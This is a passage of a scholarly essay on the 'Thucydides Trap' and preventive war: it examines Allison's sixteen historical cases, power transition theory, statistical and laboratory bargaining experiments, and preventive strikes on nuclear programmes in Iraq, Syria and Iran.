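"Inevitable" is a translator's choice. In another translation, the growth of Athens frightened the Spartans and forced them to go to war. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”*, argues that the Greek idea of necessity behind the passage is weaker than "inevitable". On this reading, Thucydides separated a long-standing fear from the particular disputes that set off the war. There would have been no war in 431 without those disputes, which the two cities might have settled peacefully if not for the fear.

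Taken alone, the sentence describes a preventive war. Sparta declared war in 432, ending a peace treaty signed in 445, and its ally Thebes began the fighting the next year. But Sparta had feared Athens for decades. After an earthquake in 465, it sent away Athenian troops who had come to help, because it suspected their intentions. Fear alone therefore can't explain the timing. Athens' recent alliance with Corcyra, which had one of the three strongest navies in Greece, may explain it by suddenly speeding up the shift in power. According to Defense Priorities (2022), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow instead argued that Athenian power was not growing at all.

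The negotiations before the war give mixed support to the commitment problem. Sparta told the Athenians they could prevent war by revoking a decree that shut Megara out of their harbours and market. That was a surprisingly small demand from a state that wanted to stop Athens from growing. Athens refused and offered arbitration, which Sparta rejected. Sparta's rejection fits the theory better, since a ruling on the disputes of 432 would not have restrained a stronger Athens later.

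Many scholars think Allison misread Thucydides. Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, call the phrase "Thucydides Trap" a product of misinterpretation. Jonathan Kirshner, in *Handle Him with Care*, reads the history more as a warning about the hubris of a great power. These objections concern what Thucydides meant, and the pattern Allison describes might still appear in later wars.

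### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's team at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for every case since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen, twelve of which ended in war. An earlier version listed fifteen cases, eleven of which ended in war.

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the team took its cases from standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. It defines "rise" as a rapid gain in relative economic and military strength, and "rule" as dominance of a region, such as continental Europe, or of a domain, such as the sea. Neither term has a numerical threshold, because there is no agreed measure of national power. A conflict counts as a war if it kills at least 1,000 people a year.

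The last column of the table shows which side first attacked or declared war, judging by the case file's own narratives.

| Period | Ruling side | Rising side | Outcome | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war | – |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War | Ruling |
| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War | Rising |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War | Rising |
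| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War | Rising |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | War | Mixed |
| Late 18th to early 19th century | Britain | France | War | Rising |
| Mid-19th century | France, Britain | Russia | War | Ruling |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War | Ruling |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China, Russia | Japan | War | Rising |
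| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war | – |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War | Rising |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | War | Rising |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War | Rising |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war | – |
| 1990s onwards | Britain, France | Germany | No war | – |

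Allison concluded in 2015 that, judging by this record, war between the United States and China was more likely than not, though not certain. He called on both governments to talk much more candidly about likely confrontations and to make substantial adjustments to accommodate what the other could not give up. His book *Destined for War* (2017) developed the argument and made the phrase "Thucydides Trap" famous.

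### Who attacked whom

The ruling power clearly moved first in only three of the twelve wars, though it should usually have done so if they were simple cases of a declining side attacking early. The political scientist Steve Chan, who wrote a book-length critique, raised this issue in a debate about his work in *H-Diplo* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). He noted that both ruling and rising states had started wars on Allison's list, and that Allison never systematically examined who started each one.

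The three wars that the ruling side began fit the theory to different degrees. In the early 1520s, Francis I of France pushed allies into invading Hapsburg lands to reverse the rise of Charles V, which the political scientist Dale Copeland considers a deliberate preventive war. In 1870, French leaders wanted to fight Prussia before it grew stronger. But Prussia's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also wanted the war and provoked it, whereas in the basic models the rising side prefers to wait. Prussia's army was already a third larger than France's, so France may have lost its advantage before it attacked. In the Crimean War, Britain and France fought to contain a Russia that proved much weaker than they had believed.

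Some of the states the case file labels as rising also attacked because they feared what would come next. Sweden's king, Gustavus Adolphus, warned his nobles in 1627 that the Catholic powers were coming closer like one wave after another. A Hapsburg general was planning a Baltic fleet that he considered defensive. Sweden invaded northern Germany in 1630. Germany in 1914 feared Russia's growth, and Japan in 1941 faced an oil embargo. A state can rise for decades and still expect to be weaker next year, so an attack by a state labeled "rising" may still have been preventive.

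The summaries also say too little about what the rising side offered, and why its opponent refused, to test for a commitment problem.

### Which pairs belong on the list

The First World War shows how much depends on the choice of pairs. Allison's main pair is Britain and Germany. In his review of Chan's book for DiCicco and colleagues, Levy objects that the Anglo-German naval race was essentially over by 1911 or 1912, and that Germany saw Russia as the main threat. The case file describes Germany's fear of Russia but lists Russia as a supporter of the ruling side. If Germany and Russia are the main pair, Germany is the declining side and strikes first.

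Levy also distinguishes struggles over one region from struggles over the global order. France and Prussia were fighting over Europe in 1870, and neither was challenging Britain's position in the world. The case file mixes the two, although they may carry different risks of war.

Critics have found missing cases of both war and peace. Chan asks why the list leaves out the Opium War between Britain and China, which still had the world's largest economy in the early nineteenth century. Levy cites the shift from Spanish to French dominance in Europe by 1648, which the case file mentions only in passing. Both cases would add wars to the list. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* cites peaceful cases, noting that Germany, Japan and China have all overtaken Russia, Britain or France in recent decades. The case file counts Germany's rise after 1990,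 so it is not obvious why the others don't qualify. If four more peaceful cases qualified, the share of wars would fall from 75 to 60 per cent.

In *Power Transitions: Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia* (2018), David Kang and Xinru Ma object to Allison's heavy reliance on European cases. They argue that the great shifts of power in East Asian history came more often from internal decay than from war between a rising state and a ruling one. If they are right, Allison's pattern may partly reflect how European states competed.

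The Belfer Center replies that its list avoids the usual problem of selection bias because it is meant to contain every case since 1500, not a sample. This defence works only if other researchers can apply the same rules and reach the same list, and even the first case required a judgement call. Portugal and Castile fought from 1475 to 1479, but the case file treats that war as a dispute over an inheritance and counts the later rivalry as peaceful. The centre has invited suggestions for additional cases, including regional rivalries and rivalries between lesser powers.

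### What twelve out of sixteen can show

The figure of 75 per cent has no comparison group. Suppose there were 40 other pairs of great powers whose rivalries lasted about as long, but in which neither side threatened to displace the other. If 30 of these pairs had also fought, the rate would be the same, and the change in ranking would explain nothing. If only 10 had fought, wars would be three times as common when a rising power threatened a ruling one. Allison's list doesn't show which is true because it includes only pairs in which one side threatened to displace the other.

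Longer rivalries are also more likely to include a war. Two states with a 1 per cent risk of war each year have a 63 per cent chance of fighting at least once in a century. The Ottoman and Hapsburg wars on the list stretch from 1526 to 1699, and several other entries cover many decades. A high share of these long entries would include a war even if the risk in any one year was small.

War has also become less common among the cases over time. Nine of the first ten ended in war, compared with three of the last six and neither of the two that began after 1945. Those two are the only cases that can be used to judge whether nuclear weapons changed the odds of war. The cases are also not independent, since the Second World War appears twice.

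Even if the sixteen cases were independent and randomly sampled, twelve wars would be compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. An average rate also does not carry over directly to a particular pair, and *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* points out that applying a general probability to a single case, such as the United States and China, requires considerable caution.

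Allison has conceded part of the criticism. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, faults the project for unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias, but notes that Allison addresses the small number of cases in his own appendix, "Seven Straw Men". Allison treats Thucydides' "inevitable" as an exaggeration, and says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to supply data for statisticians. His answer is a reasonable defence of treating the cases as warnings, but it is harder to reconcile with counting them to claim that war is more likely than not.

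The case file also offers little evidence about war in general, because by the Belfer Center's own count only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria. But those six include both world wars, so the pattern could matter a great deal even if it is rare.

### When the challenger attacks

Allison's critics often point out that he barely acknowledges the older power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* in 1958. In his account, the strongest state builds an international order that benefits itself and its allies. War becomes likely when another state is dissatisfied with that order and approaches the leading state in strength. The challenger then attacks to change the rules.

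In the commitment account, by contrast, the declining side attacks. Parity has no special role in Powell's model. In the earlier example, a rise in one side's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 leads to war, but so does a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, where the rising side never overtakes its opponent. The rising side also doesn't have to dislike the international order.

Power transition theorists have disagreed about when the challenger attacks. Organski first expected it to attack before overtaking the dominant state. In 1980, he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards. By 2000, other researchers in the same tradition had reported that the risk of war rises before the challenger overtakes the dominant state and falls afterwards. They define parity as the point where the challenger has 80 per cent of the dominant state's power.

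Levy objects that a challenger would probably lose if it attacked early, and Organski himself called such an attack foolish. The dominant state has a better reason to strike early. Some power transition theorists reply that a preventive war would break the dominant state's own rules and might split its alliances. Levy doubts that these consequences would deter it much, since its allies have more to fear from a new power that imposes a new order.

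He suggests treating attacks by the challenger and attacks by the declining state as separate routes to war, either of which may occur during a power transition. This seems the best way to read Allison's list, which includes both. But it still leaves power transition theory without an explanation of why the two sides fail to reach a bargain.

Defenders of the theory say that critics attribute too strong a claim to it. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer of Chan's book, says the theory's core claim is only that war is more likely at parity, and more likely still if one side is dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction is hard to measure. Researchers have tried using the similarity of states' alliances and the interest rates states pay, but have not agreed on a measure. Chan adds that the dominant state may itself want to change the order, and argues that the United States has often done so.

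### How Britain gave way to the United States

The main peaceful case on Allison's list is America's rise past Britain. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and by 1916 it was larger than the whole British Empire's. The two countries came close to a crisis in 1895, when the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

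Britain chose to give way to the United States. The navy's civilian head wrote in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford a larger fleet than Britain's, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of its rule that the British fleet should match the next two largest combined. By the end of 1903, Britain had made a series of concessions that accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska, and had received nothing in return.

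British leaders understood the preventive argument. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the power of the United States to "manageable proportions", and thought such a chance would not come twice. In the models' terms, Britain had missed its window for preventive attack. By 1904, the professional head of the navy was predicting an overwhelming and humiliating defeat in any war with America. A declining state that expects to lose a war has little to gain by starting one.

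That explains the peace after 1895 better than the peace before it. Britain was in a much stronger position in 1861, when it came close to war with the Union after an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. Perhaps nobody could foresee how far America would rise, or the gains from stopping it seemed too distant. British leaders may also have expected American demands to stay limited. The United States wanted control of its own hemisphere, while Germany was a growing threat much closer to Britain.

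Power transition theorists explain the case by saying the United States was satisfied. It shared Britain's institutions, stayed out of European politics and offered British investors a profitable market. Levy therefore thinks the case is a problem for Allison but not for power transition theory. The explanation is plausible, but without an agreed measure of satisfaction it is easy to call a challenger satisfied just because it did not fight. Salisbury's letters also show more anxiety than one would expect if British leaders knew America was satisfied.

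The other peaceful cases had different restraints. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe by treaty. Portugal had rejected the line the pope first proposed, but his power to excommunicate backed the settlement. After 1990, Germany did not build armed forces to match its economy, and American troops remained in Europe. In the Cold War, a direct war risked nuclear destruction that far outweighed anything either side could win. All of these restraints have counterparts in the bargaining models.

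### Declining powers that cut back

Britain's response may have been more typical than Allison's list suggests. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the economic rankings. In at least eleven, and perhaps as many as fifteen, the declining power retrenched, cutting its spending and commitments or shifting burdens to allies. Only one case, Britain's after Germany passed it in 1935, involved a war between the declining power and the state that had just overtaken it.

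MacDonald and Parent find one war in eighteen cases and Allison finds twelve in sixteen, partly because they count different things. MacDonald and Parent include any great power that lost its place to another, whereas Allison looks for a threat to a dominant power and often follows it for decades. MacDonald and Parent's count begins when one state overtakes another, so it may miss preventive attacks made earlier, when the commitment problem is most likely to cause them. But it does show that governments of declining powers usually have alternatives to war and often take them.

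Rising states can also choose how they treat a declining one. Joshua Shifrinson, in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), argues that they support a declining state when it can help them against other rivals, and are more likely to prey on it when it cannot. After 1945, for example, the United States helped sustain Britain as a partner against the Soviet Union. In the worked example, the declining side expects its opponent to take everything its new strength allows. A declining state whose help will still be useful can expect better terms, so it has less reason to attack.

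### The phrase in diplomacy

Allison's phrase became part of diplomacy between the United States and China within a few years. Martin Dempsey, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said one of his jobs was to help avoid the trap. The Chinese president Hu Jintao called for a new kind of relationship to disprove the belief that big powers are bound to clash, and his successor, Xi Jinping, adopted the idea. Some American analysts warned Barack Obama not to endorse it, fearing that doing so would commit the United States to concessions in Asia. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Xi and his team have discussed with Allison how to escape the trap.

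Xi raised the Thucydides Trap with Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, wondering whether the United States and China could overcome the drift towards war (de Guzman 2026, *‘Thucydides’ Trap’*). At the White House on 24 September, he said the trap "can be overcome", which Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, considers perhaps the most consequential statement of the visit. Trump opened the same meeting by recalling that the two countries had been allies in the Second World War (Garekar 2026, *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*).

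Hilden's *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face* quotes Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, who was not reassured. He took Xi to mean that China was rising and the United States declining, and found it odd that an American president would let this pass. Chan worries that talk like this could be self-fulfilling, because leaders who believe a dangerous transition is under way may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

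Xi's assurance also does nothing to bind a stronger China later, which is the problem Fearon described.

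## Statistical and laboratory tests of the theory

Statistical studies can supply the comparison group that Allison's list lacks, because they also cover pairs of states whose balance of strength hardly changed.

### Comparing many pairs of states

Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, combined a model with a statistical analysis. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, is dissatisfied with what it has and expects the war to cost little. Overtaking the declining state has no special importance, so a predictable shift should have the same effect whether it brings the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the declining state's strength.

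Data show that measures of a state's strength have to include the help it can expect from allies. Declining states tend to look for allies, so a rising state may overtake its rival years before it overtakes the rival's coalition. A study that counts only each state's own resources will then date the shift too early.

Kim and Morrow doubt that power shifts cause the largest wars directly, since no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They think power shifts cause small wars, some of which grow when other powers join. The First World War began as a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the Second as a war between Germany and Poland.

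Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, looked for the preventive motive itself and found that it was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both findings can be true if the motive is just as common among states that stay at peace. A historian who studies only wars will then find the motive often, even though it did not make war more likely.

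The theory is about what leaders expect, but earlier studies had mostly measured power as it was. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another goes up, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This is the most direct statistical support for the theory, because it concerns expected shifts in power and identifies the attacker. The test still assumes that leaders expected roughly what the model forecast.

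Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, point out that even this measure explains less than 1 per cent of the variance in whether conflict occurs. Because conflict is so rare, even a large effect on the risk would explain little of the variance. Suppose conflict breaks out in 1 per cent of cases overall, and half of the cases involve a large expected shift. If such a shift doubled the risk, it would explain about 0.1 per cent of the variance. If it multiplied the risk by ten, it would explain about 0.7 per cent. The measure therefore can't be used to predict which states will fight, but expected shifts may still have a large effect on the risk.

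The effect of a power shift may also depend on which state controls disputed territory. Bell (2017), in *Power, territory, and interstate conflict*, found that when the weaker of two states controls it, conflict becomes more likely as its rival grows stronger. This finding fits bargaining theory, since the rival can now demand more than it has. It is weaker evidence for preventive attack, because the rising state may start the conflict.

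*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. It reports that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely, even though they also make war more expensive to finance. In the worked example, the rising side could have prevented the attack if it had been able to borrow against its future share. Higher rates may make war more likely because they make such borrowing harder. But lenders also charge more when they expect a war, so the risk of war may instead be raising interest rates.

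Lebow reaches the least favourable verdict in *The Past and Future of War*. He collected data on wars since 1648, classified their motives, and concluded that rising, great and dominant powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. He found no support for rationalist theories of war. His findings are hard to reconcile with A. J. P. Taylor's claim that preventive wars were the rule among great powers from 1848 to 1918. They are less of a problem for bargaining theory in general, which doesn't depend on what states want. Two states can quarrel over standing and still fail to settle because one can't trust the other's promises.

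### Why the theory is hard to test

Researchers can't observe what leaders expected, or how much they cared about the distant future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, describes one attempt to measure how much they cared. It assumed that two governments look further ahead when they belong to more of the same international organisations, when their economies are growing fast and when no election is near. Each of these could also affect the risk of war in other ways. Leaders' expectations are also hard to infer from later events, because they may have concerned events that never happened. According to the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, the most dangerous power shifts are extreme but fairly unlikely. Most of these shifts would never occur, so they would not appear in statistics on armies and economies.

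A rising side may also abandon a build-up because it expects an attack. Suppose 100 states consider building up their forces, and 50 of the build-ups would provoke a war. If the states foresee 45 of those wars and drop their plans, 55 build-ups go ahead and only 5 lead to war. A researcher would find war after about 9 per cent of build-ups and might conclude that arming is fairly safe, even though fear of war had prevented most of the build-ups that would have provoked one.

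Deals can also weaken the statistical relationship between power shifts and war. Kim and Morrow argue that if both sides can see a power shift coming, the declining side should grant the rising side's demands as they arise, so grievances never build up. Chadefaux expects rising states to limit their own growth when it would otherwise bring war. A grand bargain is possible under the same conditions as a preventive war, and Frendem and colleagues think this explains why the relationship is so weak. Better data might make researchers more certain that the relationship exists, but wouldn't make it much stronger.

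They suggest that researchers distinguish between kinds of peace. A grand bargain is evidence that the declining side took the danger seriously, whereas a series of minimal concessions suggests that it saw no need to stop the shift. They made a first attempt at this with Allison's cases and found preliminary signs that declining powers often considered war and a grand bargain at the same time. This approach is sensible, but it loses much of the advantage of large samples because researchers must read the records of each government's deliberations.

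### A preventive war in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the odds of winning, tell both players those odds, and change one thing at a time. Abbink and colleagues did this with 470 students in Nanjing.

The game has two stages. In each, the rising player proposes a division of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight in either stage ends the game, cancels any earlier division and gives all 20 tokens to the winner. Each player also pays 5 tokens for fighting. The declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so it has no reason to fear an attack and need only worry about the terms it will get later.

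An early fight is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage. After that, the declining player has no good reason to fight over the second stage, because a fight would be worth only 1 token and would cost it the 10 it already has. The rising player can therefore keep everything in the second stage, and the declining player does better to fight at once. If each stage's pie counts as 1, theory predicts war when

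2P₁ − C > 1,

where P₁ is the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage and C is what each player pays to fight. In the basic version, the left side is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. (The rule that a fight cancels the earlier division is unrealistic, since a war can't take back what a state has already consumed. Abbink and colleagues chose it mainly to keep the model simple, and with these numbers theory would predict an early fight even without it.)

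Each participant played 20 rounds. Partners and roles changed at random from round to round, except in the version with fixed pairs. The table gives the share of games in which the declining player fought in the first stage.

| Version | Declining player's early chance of winning | Cost of fighting to each player | Average value of an early fight | Participants | Theory predicts | Fought early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
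| Basic | 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 80 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 0.7 | 5 | 9 | 80 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise | 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 70 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Chat before each round | 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 80 | War | 28.9% |
| Fixed pairs and roles | 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 80 | War | 37.4% |
| High cost | 0.8 | 9 | 7 | 40 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Low cost | 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 40 | War | 71.8% |

Changing the size of the shift, the cost of fighting or the ability to make promises moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. The theory is much less accurate about how often people fight. It predicts a fight every time in the basic version and none with the smaller shift, but the actual rates differed by only 16 percentage points.

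Declining players departed from the theory partly because following it gained them so little. If the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the declining player could take them for certain, or fight for an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5. Fighting was better by 1 token on average, worth about three US cents, so anyone who disliked risk even slightly might accept. Taking 10 tokens now and nothing later also gave each player half of the 20 tokens, which many players may have thought fair. Fairness can't be the full explanation, though, because when fighting cost only 1 token, the declining player fought after 65 per cent of such offers.

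A sense of fairness also caused fights that the theory doesn't predict. In the high-cost version, 7 tokens should have been enough to keep the peace, but declining players often fought unless they got 10. Rising players learned to offer 10, and early fights were rare by the later rounds. In the basic version, 11 per cent of the games that reached the second stage ended in a fight there, almost always because the rising player had offered fewer than 10 tokens in total. Fearon argued that a declining side can't credibly threaten to fight later, when it is weak, but some declining players did fight at that stage, at a cost to themselves.

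The rising players behaved much as the theory assumes. In the basic version they offered 8.3 tokens on average in the first stage and 0.47 in the second. They also had to announce in the first stage what they planned to offer in the second, but this non-binding announcement had no effect on whether the declining player fought.

### Why a binding promise helped so little

In one version of the experiment, the computer carried out whatever the rising player had promised for the second stage. The rising player could then prevent a fight by offering at least 11 tokens across the two stages. The theory therefore predicts peace, but fighting fell only from 56.6 to 44.3 per cent.

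Many rising players used their new power poorly: in 42 per cent of cases they promised fewer than 11 tokens in total. The declining player fought after 60 per cent of these offers, but also after 32 per cent of the offers that should have been enough. So even if every rising player had offered 11 or more, and declining players had responded as they did in the experiment, nearly a third of the games would still have ended in an early fight. An offer of exactly 11 only equals the average value of fighting, so a player who enjoyed a gamble lost nothing by refusing it.

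The rising players gained nothing from being able to make binding promises. The theory predicts that such promises would raise their average payoff from −1 to 9, but it was 3.7 in the basic version and 3.6 with binding promises. In the basic version, they often avoided a fight and then kept almost all of the second pie. With binding promises, they fought less but gave away more, and the declining players' average payoff rose from 10.2 to 11.8. A rising side that thinks it has a fair chance of being left alone may therefore see little reason to bind itself.

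Surprisingly, conversation worked better than binding promises, even though nobody had to keep their word. When players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, early fights fell by about half. Many pairs seem to have agreed to split everything evenly, with the declining player getting either 10 tokens and then nothing or 5 in each stage. A declining player who accepts 5 tokens in the first stage is relying on a promise of 5 more. Players refused an opening offer of 5 in 31 per cent of cases with chat, compared with 66 per cent in the basic version. Since partners changed every round, a rising player who kept such a promise couldn't expect the same partner to return the favour.

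### When the future matters more

Tingley tested a less intuitive prediction of Fearon's model, that patience makes preventive war more likely. Pairs of students divided a pie worth one dollar. After each period, the computer ended their interaction or let it continue. The chance of continuing was 0.7 for one group of 36 students and 0.3 for another. For someone who cares only about expected winnings, these chances have the same effect as discount factors of 0.7 and 0.3.

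The rising player's chance of winning a fight rose from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 afterwards, and each player paid 0.2 to fight. When δ is 0.7, the left side of Fearon's inequality, δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)², is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so the theory predicts war. When δ is 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so the rising player can keep the peace by offering about 0.73 of the first period's pie.

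Each student played the game against a series of partners, then went through the series again. In the second run, declining players rejected 63 per cent of first-period offers when the future was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it wasn't, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. But rising players also made more generous offers when the future mattered more, which hid part of the effect. Among offers of at least 0.7, the rejection rates were 61 and 35 per cent, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) used a different model and also found that people chose conflict more often as the future became more important.

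These results seem to contradict those from Nanjing, where fixed pairs fought less when they knew they would meet again. But in Nanjing the power shift started over in every round, so a rising player who had been greedy faced a strong opponent again minutes later. In Tingley's game, power shifted once and never shifted back, which is closer to the position of a declining state that will probably not regain its old advantage.

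Another recent experiment bears on Beckley's claim that states become dangerous when their growth slows. Villeval and co-authors had players choose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. Conflict was highest when economic prospects were declining and lowest when they were improving. Psychological costs and reciprocity could account for the pattern, so players may have been reacting to more than the strategic value of attacking early.

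### From students to states

Neither Tingley nor Abbink and colleagues told participants that the game was about war. In Nanjing, the players were called Person A and Person B, and they accepted or rejected offers. This neutral wording keeps national feeling and moral objections out of the results, but both may matter a great deal when real governments decide whether to attack.

Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders should respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That seems reasonable, but leaders are much less likely to fight at the same rates as students. Tingley's students leaned liberal, for example, and earlier research found that conservatives are more likely to support preventive war. Experience may also matter. The gap between Tingley's two groups was wider in the second run, so people who bargain for a living might behave more as the theory predicts.

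The small stakes in these experiments may affect how people behave, although the models' predictions stay the same if every payoff is multiplied by a million. A student who lost a fight in Nanjing was down 5 tokens and started again in the next round, whereas a government that loses a war may not survive it. Higher stakes could make leaders more eager for a safe settlement or more afraid of their future position, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

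The players also knew the exact odds in both stages, had no allies, and could not slow the shift in power. The experiments therefore show that a known power shift can make people fight more even when nobody hides information, but they do not show how often real states face a shift large enough to have this effect.

Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment in which the declining player can also use sanctions to slow the shift in power. Economic integration increases the total the players can divide but speeds up the shift. Dong and Huang expect war at a medium level of integration, where sanctions are too weak to help, and peace at a high level, where the threat of severe sanctions restrains the rising player. If they are right, a statistical study that looked for a steady rise or fall in war as trade increased could miss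 the effect.

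## Attacks on nuclear programmes and proposals to threaten AI programmes

A nuclear weapons programme fits the models better than economic growth does. A first bomb abruptly changes what a state can get by force. The state chooses to build it and could stop. The work takes years and happens in buildings that an opponent may be able to find and destroy. If states ever attack to prevent power shifts, we would expect them to attack nuclear programmes.

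### When states attack

States have mostly refrained from attacking each other's nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that both were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

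Including attacks that governments only considered captures cases where the motive was present but something else prevented a strike. In 1963, for example, American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's nuclear programme. India considered striking Pakistan's nuclear facilities in the 1980s, and the United States drew up plans to strike North Korea's in 1994.

None of the three conditions concerns the size of the power shift. Britain's first bomb in 1952 and France's in 1960 were also large shifts, but their allies had no dispute with them worth a war. Fearon's model assumes a serious dispute, and these findings suggest that preventive attack depends heavily on there being one. The data also mix peacetime strikes with wartime ones, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. A state already at war risks much less by bombing one more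 target, so the wartime cases do little to explain why a state would attack in peacetime.

### Osirak, 1981

In the 1970s Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France and began building it near Baghdad. Iranian jets damaged the site slightly in September 1980, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor. The Israeli government said it had to act before Iraq loaded the fuel, since bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. That gave Israel a window of only a few weeks or months. (The prime minister, Menachem Begin, also faced an election three weeks later.)

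Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back, and it never rebuilt the reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one afterwards, based on enriching uranium. This route was harder and slower, and the programme was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter had argued in 2005 that Osirak was a poor route to a weapon because French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any misuse.

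Defenders of the raid can answer that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb anyway, and that having to pursue it by another route delayed him. After he invaded Kuwait, the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme before he had a bomb. But Israel could not have counted on that in 1981, and there is no agreed estimate of how much time the raid gained.

A strike that only delays a power shift is worth much less than the war in the basic models, which settles the dispute permanently. If an opponent's bomb would reduce the declining side's share of the pie by 0.4 in every period from the next one on, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the loss has a present value of 3.6. A strike that ended the programme would prevent all of that loss, while one that delayed the bomb by two periods would prevent only 0.68 of it.

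If the strike also makes the target determined to get a bomb, the attacker faces a certain loss of 2.92. Waiting would have been better unless the target was at least 81 per cent likely to build the bomb anyway, even before counting what the attacker loses in the attack itself. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about Iraq's intentions before the Osirak raid, the likelihood in that case may well have been below 81 per cent.

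### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it had contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Israel had first asked President Bush to bomb it, but he declined, partly because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme.

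Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence let President Assad deny that there had been a reactor, which made it easier for him not to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

This strike looks the most successful of the three, because there is no public evidence that Syria tried again. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the bombing, since Syria had relied on foreign help, and from 2011 the government lost much of the country, including the area around Al Kibar, in a civil war. Finding out what Syria had been doing took many years. In September 2026, after Assad had fallen, the British statement to the IAEA's board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), praised the country for helping to resolve questions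 that had been open for fifteen years.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to reach buried targets. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The attack on Iran left its enriched uranium unaccounted for, and Iran has not said what happened to it. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attack. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that this could yield enough material for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, and getting there from 60 per cent takes much less work than reaching 60 per cent.

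Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

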